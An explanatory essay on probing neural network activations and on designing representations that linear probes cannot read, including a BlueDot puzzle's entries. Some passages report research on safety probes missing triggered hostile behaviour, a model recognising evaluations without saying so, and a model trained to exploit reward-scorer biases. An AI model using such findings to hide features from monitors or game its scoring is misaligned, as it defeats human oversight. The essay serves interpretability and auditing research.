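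An auditor can't easily build such a control for a feature of whole texts, such as "mentions a country". Unlike words, whole texts usually don't recur between the training and test sets, so even a probe that memorized every training label would gain little on the test set. Comparing the network with untrained copies is more practical for these features.

### How much information a layer can hold

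Pimentel and colleagues also made a more basic argument, which starts from the fact that layers can't add information about the input. In terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another,

I(label; activation) ≤ I(label; input)

If every input has its own activation, the activation contains as much information about a feature as the input does, because in principle one could recover the input from the activation. This is also true of an untrained network. An ideal probe would therefore get the same result at every layer that keeps inputs distinct, and one could not tell from its score what the network had learned. Hewitt and Liang had noticed the same difficulty, writing that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless layer.

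One response is to measure how easily a simple probe can extract information from a layer, rather than how much information the layer holds. Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that researchers who want to measure information should use the best-performing probe they can find, because a weaker one underestimates how much is there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) add in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no prior reason to expect them to store information linearly. Researchers who prefer linear probes are therefore partly assuming that storage is linear.

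This view is clearly right for an auditor checking whether a model still contains dangerous knowledge. An attacker can use any decoder, including one that recovers knowledge stored nonlinearly.

A flexible probe's success can also be strong evidence in such an audit, despite the inequality. Suppose the auditor asks a model what year an event took place, and the question doesn't contain the year. A probe trained on other events can't have learned this date from its training examples. If it gets the dates of new events right, those dates must have come from the network's weights. Mutual information doesn't capture this because it allows for a decoder that already has the answer to every question. A feature like "mentions a country" is different, since a good probe can learn to detect it from the text alone. An auditor can check which case applies by training the same probe on the network's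 input. Only the improvement over that score is evidence of what the network added.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a compromise in which the probe can be flexible, but its score also reflects how hard the feature was to learn. In this setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. With one, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave the correct answer. If a probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 labels and 0.99 for the rest, the total is about 113 bits. If it needs 800 labels to reach 0.99, the total is about 803 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the feature was much easier for the first to learn.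 Voita and Titov report that, unlike selectivity, their measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

### What linear removal leaves behind

Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, reports that linear and flexible probes gave conflicting results on networks that predict properties of molecules. Steier wanted to know what the networks' activations reveal about a molecule's structure beyond its composition, meaning which elements it contains and in what proportions. So Steier fitted a linear regression from composition to the activations and subtracted its predictions from them.

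As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass from what remained. Mass depends only on composition, so the probes should have found nothing. The score was R², the share of variance a probe explains, which is 0 if the probe always guesses the average. Linear probes scored about 0 on all six networks. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the answers of many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

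Steier's explanation is that the regression removes only the linear traces of composition. To see how much can remain, suppose x counts the oxygen atoms in a molecule, the values 0 to 3 are equally common, and a layer stores x² and x³.

| x | x² | x² after removal | x³ | x³ after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 8 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 27 | 4.8 |

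After removal, neither coordinate has any covariance with x, so a linear probe explains none of the variance in x. But each value of x still has a different pair of coordinates, so a decision tree can recover x exactly.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of work. That is sensible for Steier's question, since a tree that seems to detect structure might be using leftover composition. But a linear probe would mislead an auditor checking whether composition was gone, because it misses the leftover composition that the trees detect.

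### Findings in untrained networks

Some positive results have even less to do with what a network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in which probes and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

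The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random copies of the network as well. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper tried this with 100 copies on three linear probing tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on BERT easily beat guessing at every layer but did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers after them. The embeddings alone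 gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that, so training had added something.

These comparisons are easy to overinterpret. The sentiment result is a null result, and the gap between BERT and its random copies widened in the later layers, so a larger test might have found a difference. The paper also warns that the other layers don't necessarily lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings and remains after the random layers. An auditor who moves to a stronger probe should also run it on the random copies, since their scores may rise too.

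### Features that no efficient probe can learn

A flexible probe can also fail on a feature that the activations fully determine. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) derives a limit of this kind from cryptography. A pseudorandom function turns an input and a secret key into a string of bits. Anyone with the key can compute the bits quickly, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random bits without it. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

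Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first of these bits is 1, which happens for half of all inputs. By the theorem, no efficient algorithm can learn from examples of the model's behavior to predict misbehavior on new inputs noticeably better than chance.

To prove this, suppose an efficient learner could label 60% of new inputs correctly. We could train it on labels from a box that contains either the pseudorandom function or a supply of coin tosses, then test it on new labels from the same box. It would get about 50% right with coin tosses, because old tosses don't help predict new ones, and 60% with the function. The learner would therefore tell the two apart, which by assumption no efficient algorithm can do.

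Haralambiev points out that a more flexible probe doesn't help. A large enough MLP could compute the function if somebody set its weights by hand, but efficient training wouldn't find those weights. The probe would memorize its training examples and do no better than chance on new ones.

Here the labelled examples contain enough information to decode the feature, but learning to decode it from them is infeasible. With a 128-bit key, about 140 labelled inputs would usually be enough to identify the key, but trying every possible key at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

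How far the limit applies to a real network depends on the layer. The network has to compute the function somewhere to act on it, and its weights contain the key. In layers before that computation, the activations may be no more helpful than the input, and the limit holds. In later layers, the answer could lie along a single direction, where a linear probe would find it. Haralambiev's proof avoids this case by treating the network's internal computation as a black box. Haralambiev acknowledges the gap in a modelling note and conjectures that trained weights could hide the computation from someone who can see inside the network.

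The paper's experiments don't show that training produces such features. The models became hostile when asked about losing weight, a topic that an ordinary text classifier could learn to recognize. So a pseudorandom trigger can't explain the cases where probes missed the hostility. Haralambiev lists the complexity of real triggers as an open question. The theorem rules out any guarantee that a strong enough probe will find whatever a layer determines, but it gives an auditor little reason to expect such features in ordinary models.

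### Decoding and use

A probe that does generalize may still be a poor guide to what the model does. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three kinds of syntax probe, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, on 32 language models. They compared the probes' accuracy with each model's score on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable English. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable one.

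None of the three probes significantly predicted which models did better on the benchmark as a whole. Differences in the structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation between models. Probe accuracy was significantly related to model performance on only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words like "himself" and what they refer to. That result may be a coincidence, because the accuracy of a control probe trained on word meanings also correlated strongly with performance on one of the grammatical tasks. On the hardest pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the relevant link in the parse tree, such as the one between subject and verb. Its success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases.

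This means that a high probe score can't replace a test of behavior. But all 32 models might still use the syntax the probes found and differ in other ways that matter more for BLiMP.

Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a feature. Suppose a safety monitor tracks a unit direction v that predicts when the model will refuse a request. The auditor can test whether v is sufficient to change the behavior by adding it to the activations and seeing whether refusals increase. To test whether v is necessary, the auditor can remove it by replacing each activation h with h − (v·h)v and see whether refusals decrease. Directions for refusal and for flattery sometimes pass the first test and fail the second, and the result can depend on whether the auditor found the direction by taking the difference between the class means or by fitting a logistic regression.

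A toy network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this can happen. It copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A probe on A predicts the output perfectly, and setting A to 1 forces the output to 1. But setting A to 0 changes nothing, because B still carries the input. This doesn't show that A is unused, since the network would depend on A if B were removed. An auditor has to remove the nodes together as well as one at a time to see that both matter.

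Flexibility also weakens the evidence from interventions. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that a network might be following and look for a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable through the map always has the effect that the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Most of this work uses linear maps, although the definition doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, some map will match practically any network to any algorithm with the same outputs. The proof's main assumptions are that each input has its own activation and that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

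Under those assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation and assigns the algorithm's variables the values they would have for that input. After a change to one variable, it returns an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's new answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, just as an MLP probe can compute an XOR.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "After Ana and Luis had lunch, Luis gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Ana". When the maps were flexible, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task perfectly, and so did trained models too small to do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so a map's complexity does carry information about the model. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh that complexity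 against the map's accuracy. The proof doesn't cover linear maps, so the single coordinate that flipped outputs in BlueDot's puzzle is still good evidence.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that, unlike a probe, needs no preset label. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the audited model. The first receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The second attempts to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

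This objective does not require readable English, so the team first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Because the reader is a whole language model, it may also detect information that the audited model stores nonlinearly.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. This led the team to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. An auditor would be very unlikely to train a probe for that in advance.

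The team also looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions suggested this. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The team could not check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the flagging rate fell or stayed the same in all 11.

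In another test, an automated auditor investigated a model that developers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. With the descriptions, the auditor could discover this without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to verify individual claims.

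As with other flexible probes, the model that writes the descriptions could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In the test with the hidden objective, this model started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the biases. A description that mentions the biases is good evidence that the audited model contains information about them, but weaker evidence that this activation represented them.

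A description that omits a feature is only weak evidence that the feature is absent. On an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention it. A description could omit a feature that contributes little to the variance with almost no effect on the reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that models can't put some information into words at all. Omissions also depend on the layer. In the test with the hidden objective, descriptions from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring system, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is impractical to describe every token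 of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the auditor has to choose which ones to examine.

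## Ranking hidden features by the simplest probe that finds them

Quadratic probes can find some features that linear probes miss, and probes of higher degree can find some that both miss. We can therefore rank a feature by the simplest probe that finds it, instead of just calling it hidden. This requires a measure of how much a family of probes can find, and a series of families ordered from simple to complex.

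### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a family can find by how much its best member improves on a constant guess:

usable information = log loss of the best constant guess − log loss of the best probe in the family

If half the inputs have a feature, the best constant guess has a log loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Suppose the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.50 nats and the best quadratic probe reduces it to 0.10. The layer then holds 0.19 nats of usable information about the feature for linear probes and 0.59 for quadratic ones.

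Xu and colleagues require every family to include the constant guesses, which most probes can make by setting their weights to zero. Usable information is therefore never negative, and a feature is hidden from a family under log loss exactly when the family's usable information about it is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues built their definition of guarded activations on this measure. Adding probes to a family never reduces the usable information. For the family of all possible functions, usable information equals the mutual information between the feature and the activation.

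Mutual information with a feature of the input can't grow from one layer to the next, but usable information can. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted and original texts hold the same information, since a reader with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other, but an ordinary language program can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. BlueDot's network does something similar when it makes "country" linear again after the audited layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to representations in general, which may hold a lot of information about a label but little that a given family of probes can use.

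An auditor can only estimate usable information, because the true value is an average over all inputs. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. The bound is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for more flexible probe families. It is also loose. If a linear probe predicts a number, and its inputs, labels and weights all have length at most 1, the bound guarantees with 90% confidence that the error from 10,000 examples is below about 0.32, but the usable information itself can't exceed 0.5. An auditor will usually learn more by measuring log loss on held-out inputs.

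### The lowest degree that gains anything

A polynomial probe of degree k is a linear probe whose inputs are all the products of up to k coordinates, including squares and higher powers. The equal-means argument for linear probes therefore also applies to polynomial probes. If every one of these products has the same average in both classes, polynomial probes of degree k gain nothing under any convex loss. Under log loss the converse also holds, so if any of the averages differ, some probe of degree k does gain. Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove both results in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*.

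We define a feature's rank as the lowest degree at which polynomial probes beat the constant guess. Features with unequal class means have rank 1, the XOR pattern has rank 2, and the concentric circles example has rank 4. An invertible affine change of coordinates doesn't change the polynomial families, so it doesn't change the rank either.

If the activations are bounded and the two classes are distributed differently, the averages must differ at some degree. Every feature present in a layer therefore has a finite rank. Finding it can take a lot of computation, because the number of averages to compare rises steeply with the degree.

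In a real sample, the class means almost never match exactly, so nearly every feature would have rank 1 if we applied the definition literally. The auditor has to ignore gains below a chosen minimum, such as 0.01 nats on held-out inputs. With a sensible minimum, "country" has rank 2 at the puzzle's audited layer and rank 1 at the layers on either side, so a feature's rank depends on the layer.

### Parity of three bits

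The smallest feature of rank 3 is the parity of three coordinates, each either 1 or −1. We assume that the eight combinations, which are the corners of a cube, are equally common. The feature is present when the product h₁h₂h₃ is 1, meaning that an even number of coordinates are −1.

The corners with the feature are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the corners without it are their opposites. In each class, every coordinate is 1 at two corners and −1 at the other two, so it averages 0. Any two coordinates have the same sign at two corners and different signs at the other two, so their product also averages 0. Every coordinate's square is 1. The two classes therefore have the same averages up to degree 2, and linear and quadratic probes get no usable information. The product of all three coordinates is 1 at every corner with the feature and −1 at every corner without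 it, so a probe of degree 3 can get the full 0.69 nats.

Lee and Kondor tested features of higher rank by placing 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 scored at chance, while probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points. More data wouldn't have helped the lower-degree probes, because they couldn't fit the 2N training points.

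The rank of parity also depends on how common each combination is. Lee and Kondor's experiments on subject–verb agreement included a label that was the XOR of agreement and past tense. Since agreement is an XOR-like combination of two properties, this label has the form of a three-bit parity. If the three properties were balanced and independent, a probe of degree 2 would do no better than chance. But on scores derived from Pythia's activations, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.64, and adding a single product raised it to about 0.80. Imbalance could explain this. If only 20% of the verbs were in the past tense, for example, agreement alone would match the label 80% of the time, and a single product is enough to detect agreement.

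### Easier ways to read the same corners

Other probes and scores can make parity look much easier than its rank suggests. The table groups the corners by the sum of their coordinates.

| h₁ + h₂ + h₃ | Corners | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | no |
| −1 | 3 | yes |
| −3 | 1 | no |

The rule "yes if the sum is negative" divides the cube with a single plane and is right at six of the eight corners. Every face of the cube has the XOR pattern, so any plane makes at least one mistake on each of two opposite faces, and no plane can get more than six corners right. Linear probes can therefore reach 75% accuracy on a feature they have no usable information about. Used as a score, the negative of the sum also has an AUC of 0.56.

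A probe that accepts a band of distances from the corner (1, 1, 1) classifies seven of the eight corners correctly. The squared distances in the four rows are 0, 4, 8 and 12. A band around 8 contains three corners, all with the feature, so the only mistake is leaving out (1, 1, 1), which also has it. On these corners, the band is equivalent to a quadratic rule that (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 1)² must be small. A quadratic probe can therefore reach an accuracy of 87.5% and an AUC of 0.75 here, but it can't beat a constant guess under log loss.

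With an unrestricted readout, one projection is enough to classify all eight corners correctly. The sum takes only four values, and a rule with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2 can give each value the right label. Ranking features by the number of directions a probe needs, with any readout allowed, would therefore give parity the same rank as a linear feature. Every other labelling of the corners would get that rank or lower, because h₁ + 2h₂ + 4h₃ has a different value at each corner and a readout could label each value separately.

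A feature's rank also depends on side information. Among the corners with h₁ = 1, the feature depends only on whether h₂ and h₃ have the same sign, so its rank is 2. If h₂ is also known, the rank is 1. He et al. allow for this in their chest X-ray tests by giving the attacker the diagnosis as well as the activations.

An auditor who chose among these options after seeing the results could report almost any level of difficulty for the same eight points. The auditor therefore has to fix the family, the readout, the score and any side information before the audit.

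### The order of a predicate

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a similar ranking in their 1969 book on perceptrons, early neural networks that take a weighted vote among simple tests of an image. They called a yes-or-no property of a figure a predicate. A predicate's order is the smallest k for which a weighted vote among tests that each depend on at most k points can decide it correctly for every figure.

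*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* uses convexity as an example. For every pair of points, a test checks whether both points are in the figure while their midpoint is not. The figure is convex exactly when none of these tests is positive. Each test involves only three points, so convexity has an order of at most 3, even though it seems to depend on the whole figure.

Any test of k on-or-off points can be written as a polynomial of degree k or less. The order is therefore the lowest degree of a polynomial that is positive for every input with the property and negative for every input without it. Computer scientists now call this the threshold degree.

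For three-bit parity, the order is 3. To prove this, suppose some polynomial has the right sign at every corner, and average it over all orderings of the coordinates. The average still has the right signs, and on the corners it depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃. As the sum goes from −3 to 3, the sign changes three times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least 3. The same argument gives n-bit parity an order of n. According to *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009), this averaging technique was still essentially the only method for analysing threshold degree forty years later.

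The order of a feature doesn't depend on how common each input is, because the polynomial has to classify all of them correctly. The order is also never lower than the rank. A polynomial that is positive throughout one class and negative throughout the other has a different average in each class, so at least one of its products must too.

The order can be much higher than the rank, though. Suppose we add a fourth coordinate, h₄, which is also 1 or −1, and define a new feature that is present when the parity condition holds and h₄ is 1. The table shows the usable information, in nats, for polynomial probes of each degree.

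| Highest degree | Parity of three bits | Parity and h₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

A linear probe gains something on the new feature by reading h₄, so the rank is 1, but a probe needs degree at least 3 to get every input right. An auditor who stopped at the first gain would miss the parity. Reporting the gain at every degree avoids this. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) uses a similar summary, the degree profile, which gives the share of a function's weight at each degree. If yes is coded as 1 and no as −1, the new feature has a quarter of its weight at each of degrees 0, 1, 3 and 4.

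Order is not much use for comparing very complicated features. Anthony (2026) proved in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that almost every yes-or-no function of n bits has an order of about n/2. For 20 bits, the order is about 10, and a polynomial of degree 10 has 616,666 coefficients for 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a probe of that size mostly memorises. The rank of a random labelling, by contrast, is nearly always 1 if we set no minimum gain, because its class means will differ slightly by chance. With 20 bits, a linear probe typically gains about 0.00001 nats on such a labelling.

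### Correlation immunity

Cryptographers arrived at the same matching of averages because they needed functions that hide their inputs. *Correlation-immunity of nonlinear combining functions for cryptographic applications* (Siegenthaler, 1984) studies ciphers in which several shift registers run side by side. Each register turns a secret starting state into a long sequence of bits, and a function combines the registers' current bits into one bit of the key. If the output correlates with a single register, an attacker can search for that register's starting state separately. With three registers of 20 bits each, the attacker then has about a million states to try for that register, instead of about a billion billion for all three together.

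A function is correlation immune of order m if its output is statistically independent of any m of its inputs, when the inputs are independent fair coin tosses. In *Asymptotic enumeration of correlation-immune boolean functions* (2009), Canfield, Greenhill and colleagues call such a function resilient if it also outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs. Siegenthaler measured security by m + 1, the smallest number of registers an attacker must consider together.

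*Building Correlation Immune Functions from Sets of Mutually Orthogonal Cellular Automata* (2022) gives an equivalent condition for correlation immunity of order m that is easy to check by hand. In a list of the inputs whose output is yes, any m columns must contain every combination of values equally often. In the list of the four corners with the parity feature, any two coordinates take each of the four pairs of values exactly once, so three-bit parity is correlation immune of order 2.

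Xiao and Massey proved in *A spectral characterization of correlation-immune combining functions* (1988) that a function is correlation immune of order m exactly when its Walsh transform is zero at every weight from 1 to m. For inputs of 1 and −1, each value of the transform measures how strongly the output correlates with the product of a chosen set of inputs, and the weight is the number of inputs in the set. If all corners are equally common, polynomial probes of degree m gain nothing exactly when this condition holds. The rank is therefore Siegenthaler's m + 1. *Degree Lower Bounds for Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2026) calls the same number the minimum Fourier degree.

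If a feature is correlation immune of order m, no probe, however flexible, can learn anything about it from m coordinates. For example, an MLP probe that is given only two of the three parity coordinates does no better than a linear one. But correlation immunity depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the cube until one coordinate is proportional to h₁ + h₂ + h₃, that coordinate alone determines the feature, although the polynomial rank is still 3.

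### Where other measures disagree with degree

A feature's degree is a poor guide to how many examples a probe needs to find it. Suppose the feature is the parity of three unknown coordinates out of 64, each 1 or −1. A full probe of degree 3 has 47,905 coefficients to fit. A learner that knew to look for parities of three coordinates could instead try all 41,664 ways to choose them, and about 25 labelled examples would usually be enough to rule out all but the right one. A feature of degree 2 that depends on 2,080 unrelated weights for squares and products would need far more data, despite its lower degree.

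Cryptographers also measure degree using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. If the bits are 0 and 1, parity is their sum in this arithmetic, so it has degree 1. A function of n bits that is correlation immune of order m has degree at most n − m in this arithmetic, so the functions best hidden from ordinary polynomial probes are among the simplest by this measure. With enough examples, an auditor could find the parity of any set of coordinates by solving linear equations.

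A feature's degree can also be very different from the size of the smallest network that computes it. A network can compute the parity of 64 bits with 64 hidden units, each of which turns on when the number of ones reaches a certain value. But this feature has order 64, and a full polynomial of that degree on 64 coordinates would have more than 10³⁷ coefficients.

Even a combination of two linear features can have a high order. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 2009) corrects a proof by Minsky and Papert that, for any n, two predicates of order 1 exist whose AND has an order greater than n. Two hidden units and an output unit can compute such a feature. An auditor who thought to probe for the two parts separately would find both with linear probes and could combine the answers. *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013) recounts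 that Minsky and Papert also found a formula whose order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of inputs. The formula is an OR of several ANDs in which each input appears only once, and a network needs only one hidden unit for each AND.

Voita and Titov's description length, measured in bits, is closer to what an auditor experiences when training a probe. Quirke and Belrose compute it as the area under the learning curve, which plots log loss on new examples against training set size. Their experiments test whether low-degree information makes a feature easier to learn. They cite earlier evidence that networks learn to use differences in mean and covariance before more complicated patterns, which suggests that low-degree information should help.

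They edited three sets of labelled images to remove such differences and trained new networks on the results. Removing the differences between class means with LEACE increased the description length for every type of network. Removing the differences in covariance as well had mixed results, although it should have made the classes even harder to learn. Simple feedforward networks generally needed more bits, but ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, needed fewer than with any other erasure method and eventually reached a lower loss than on the unedited images.

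The editing method caused part of this result. It transformed each class differently, so it could add new information about the label in products of three or more coordinates, and the larger networks learned to use that information. Quirke and Belrose therefore tried another method without this side effect, which adjusted the images directly until almost no quadratic information remained. For convolutional networks, it still gave a shorter description length than LEACE, perhaps because the edits worked like data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). So these networks learned features with almost no usable information at degrees 1 and 2 more easily than features that had lost only their linear information.

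## A stricter standard for calling a representation stranger

For the puzzle's third task, BlueDot asked entrants to train a network with "an even weirder representation" and left it to them to "define and defend" what they had made.

The puzzle's network already has a representation that a linear probe can't read. If that is what makes a representation weird, a new network could only match it, so this definition can't show that the new representation is stranger.

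Some entrants also trained an MLP probe to show that the feature was still present, but the two scores together don't help much with ranking representations by strangeness. The puzzle's network has an AUC of 0.487 for the linear probe and 0.987 for the MLP, while an entry in which the country texts form two separate clumps has 0.519 and 0.974. A layer could also produce similar scores by storing the feature in one squared coordinate or as the parity of three coordinates.

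Rank, the lowest degree at which a polynomial probe gains anything, separates those two cases. "Country" has rank 2 at the audited layer, so a stranger feature should have a rank of at least 3. But rank depends only on the activations at one layer, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the feature or whether an adjacent layer contains a linear copy of it.

### The requirements

Nobody seems to have published a standard that covers all of this, so we assemble one here from the ways in which audits and entries have gone wrong. A claim that a layer stores a feature in a stranger form than the usual probes can read should meet five requirements:

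- The network's later layers recover the feature accurately.
- Editing the part of the activation said to hold the feature changes the network's answer about that feature and mostly leaves its other answers alone.
- Linear, quadratic and centred radial probes all score at chance on the layer's full state.
- No readable copy remains elsewhere in the layer or in the layers directly before and after it.
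- The same probes, given the same amount of data, succeed on positive controls.

We call a probe centred radial if it uses distance from the average activation, with either a single threshold or a band. The probe may learn its metric from the labels, so it can ignore irrelevant coordinates. Only the band version can do anything that a quadratic probe cannot.

"At chance" also needs a definition. The auditor decides beforehand how large a gain over chance to ignore, fits each probe by minimizing log loss, and scores it on new texts by log loss and AUC. Suppose the auditor wants the whole 95% interval for the AUC to lie below 0.55. With 1,500 texts split evenly between the classes, the interval extends about 0.03 to each side, so the measured AUC has to be about 0.52 or lower.

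### What each requirement rules out

An activation unique to one text also determines irrelevant properties of that text, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Probes would probably score at chance on that property, but nobody would say that a network trained to detect foods and countries represents it. Requiring later layers to recover the feature excludes such cases. It also excludes features the network has discarded, which every probe would also miss.

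Recovering a label from an activation doesn't show which part of the activation the later layers use. In an early version of the entry that stored "country" on two spherical shells, distance from the centre, measured in three reserved coordinates, predicted the label with an AUC of 0.9998. But moving those coordinates from one shell to the other changed the logit for "country", the score that the network converts into a probability, by only 0.02, which would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.505. A linear probe on the whole layer also had an AUC of 0.9998, so the network was evidently using an ordinary linear representation of "country" instead of the shells. In the final version, the same edit changed the logit by 3.5, enough to move a probability from 0.15 to 0.85.

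The quadratic probe excludes the puzzle's network, the band excludes the concentric circles, and testing on the full state excludes codes that look hidden only because the auditor probed a few chosen coordinates. One team arranged two coordinates of the audited layer so that positive texts lay on a circle and negative texts at its centre. The radius predicted sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on all 64 coordinates still scored 0.93.

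An auditor should also set aside the coordinates that supposedly hold the code and train an MLP probe on the others, to check for copies of the feature. A linear or quadratic probe on some of the coordinates is a special case of one on all of them, so with enough data it can't find anything new, but a more flexible probe can. One entrant built a code in which eight coordinates act as lockers, and found that early versions also kept nonlinear copies of "country" outside them. The network might have been using those copies, in which case the lockers would have been at best part of the explanation.

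Copies in neighbouring layers matter because an auditor who routinely probes every layer would find the feature there without suspecting an unusual code, as with "country" in the puzzle.

Positive controls guard against weak probes. One entrant reported label counts for 1,500 texts. If a new network used all 64 coordinates, a full quadratic probe would have more parameters than that, and an entrant might mistake overfitting for strangeness in the representation.

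The seven features that the network stores as directions are good controls for linear probes, but they don't test whether a quadratic probe can use products. To test that, the auditor can take the XOR of each of the 21 pairs of features. For example, the XOR of "mentions a food" and "mentions a person" is true when a text mentions exactly one of them. This label depends on the product of two linear scores, so a quadratic probe should find it. The auditor should drop any pair whose XOR a linear probe can also read, because a quadratic probe could then succeed without using products.

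A control for the band probe is just as easy to make. The auditor chooses a plane in activation space, measures how far each text's activation lies from the average within that plane, and labels the texts in the middle half of the distances "yes" and the rest "no". A band of distances then separates the two groups perfectly. Distance alone has an AUC of 0.5, because half of the "no" texts lie closer to the centre than every "yes" text and the other half lie farther away.

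### How the published entries do

BlueDot gave the first prize to Gustavo Korzune Gurgel, but no write-up of the winning network seems to be public. Several other entrants have described their networks, which the table compares with the puzzle's own.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe that reads the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle's own | AUC 0.487 | Squared position on one axis, AUC 0.976 |
| Two clumps | AUC 0.519 | MLP, AUC 0.974; quadratic not reported |
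| Lockers | Accuracy 0.636 | Quadratic, accuracy about 0.99 |
| Spherical shells | AUC 0.62 | Distance from the centre, AUC above 0.99 |
| Helix | AUC 0.60 | Distance from the helix, AUC above 0.99 |
| Ring in the update between layers | Chance on two coordinates, but succeeds on the full update | Distance from the centre |

None of these networks meets the standard, but the entrants were free to make them interesting in other ways, such as with an elegant shape or a code that changes with the input.

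In this network, texts that mention a country form two separate groups, with the other texts in a band between them. The linear AUC of 0.519 is consistent with chance if the test used about 1,500 texts. However, it seems to cover only the two dimensions set aside for "country", so we don't know how well a linear probe would do on the full state.

The entrant didn't report a quadratic score, but based on the description, a quadratic probe would almost certainly detect the feature. The arrangement is the reverse of the puzzle's, with the country texts on the outside.

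The clumps emerged without the entrant specifying them; training only discouraged the network from making "country" linearly readable. When the entrant tried to impose a shape of two discs, the country texts merged into a single cloud and the linear AUC rose to 0.65.

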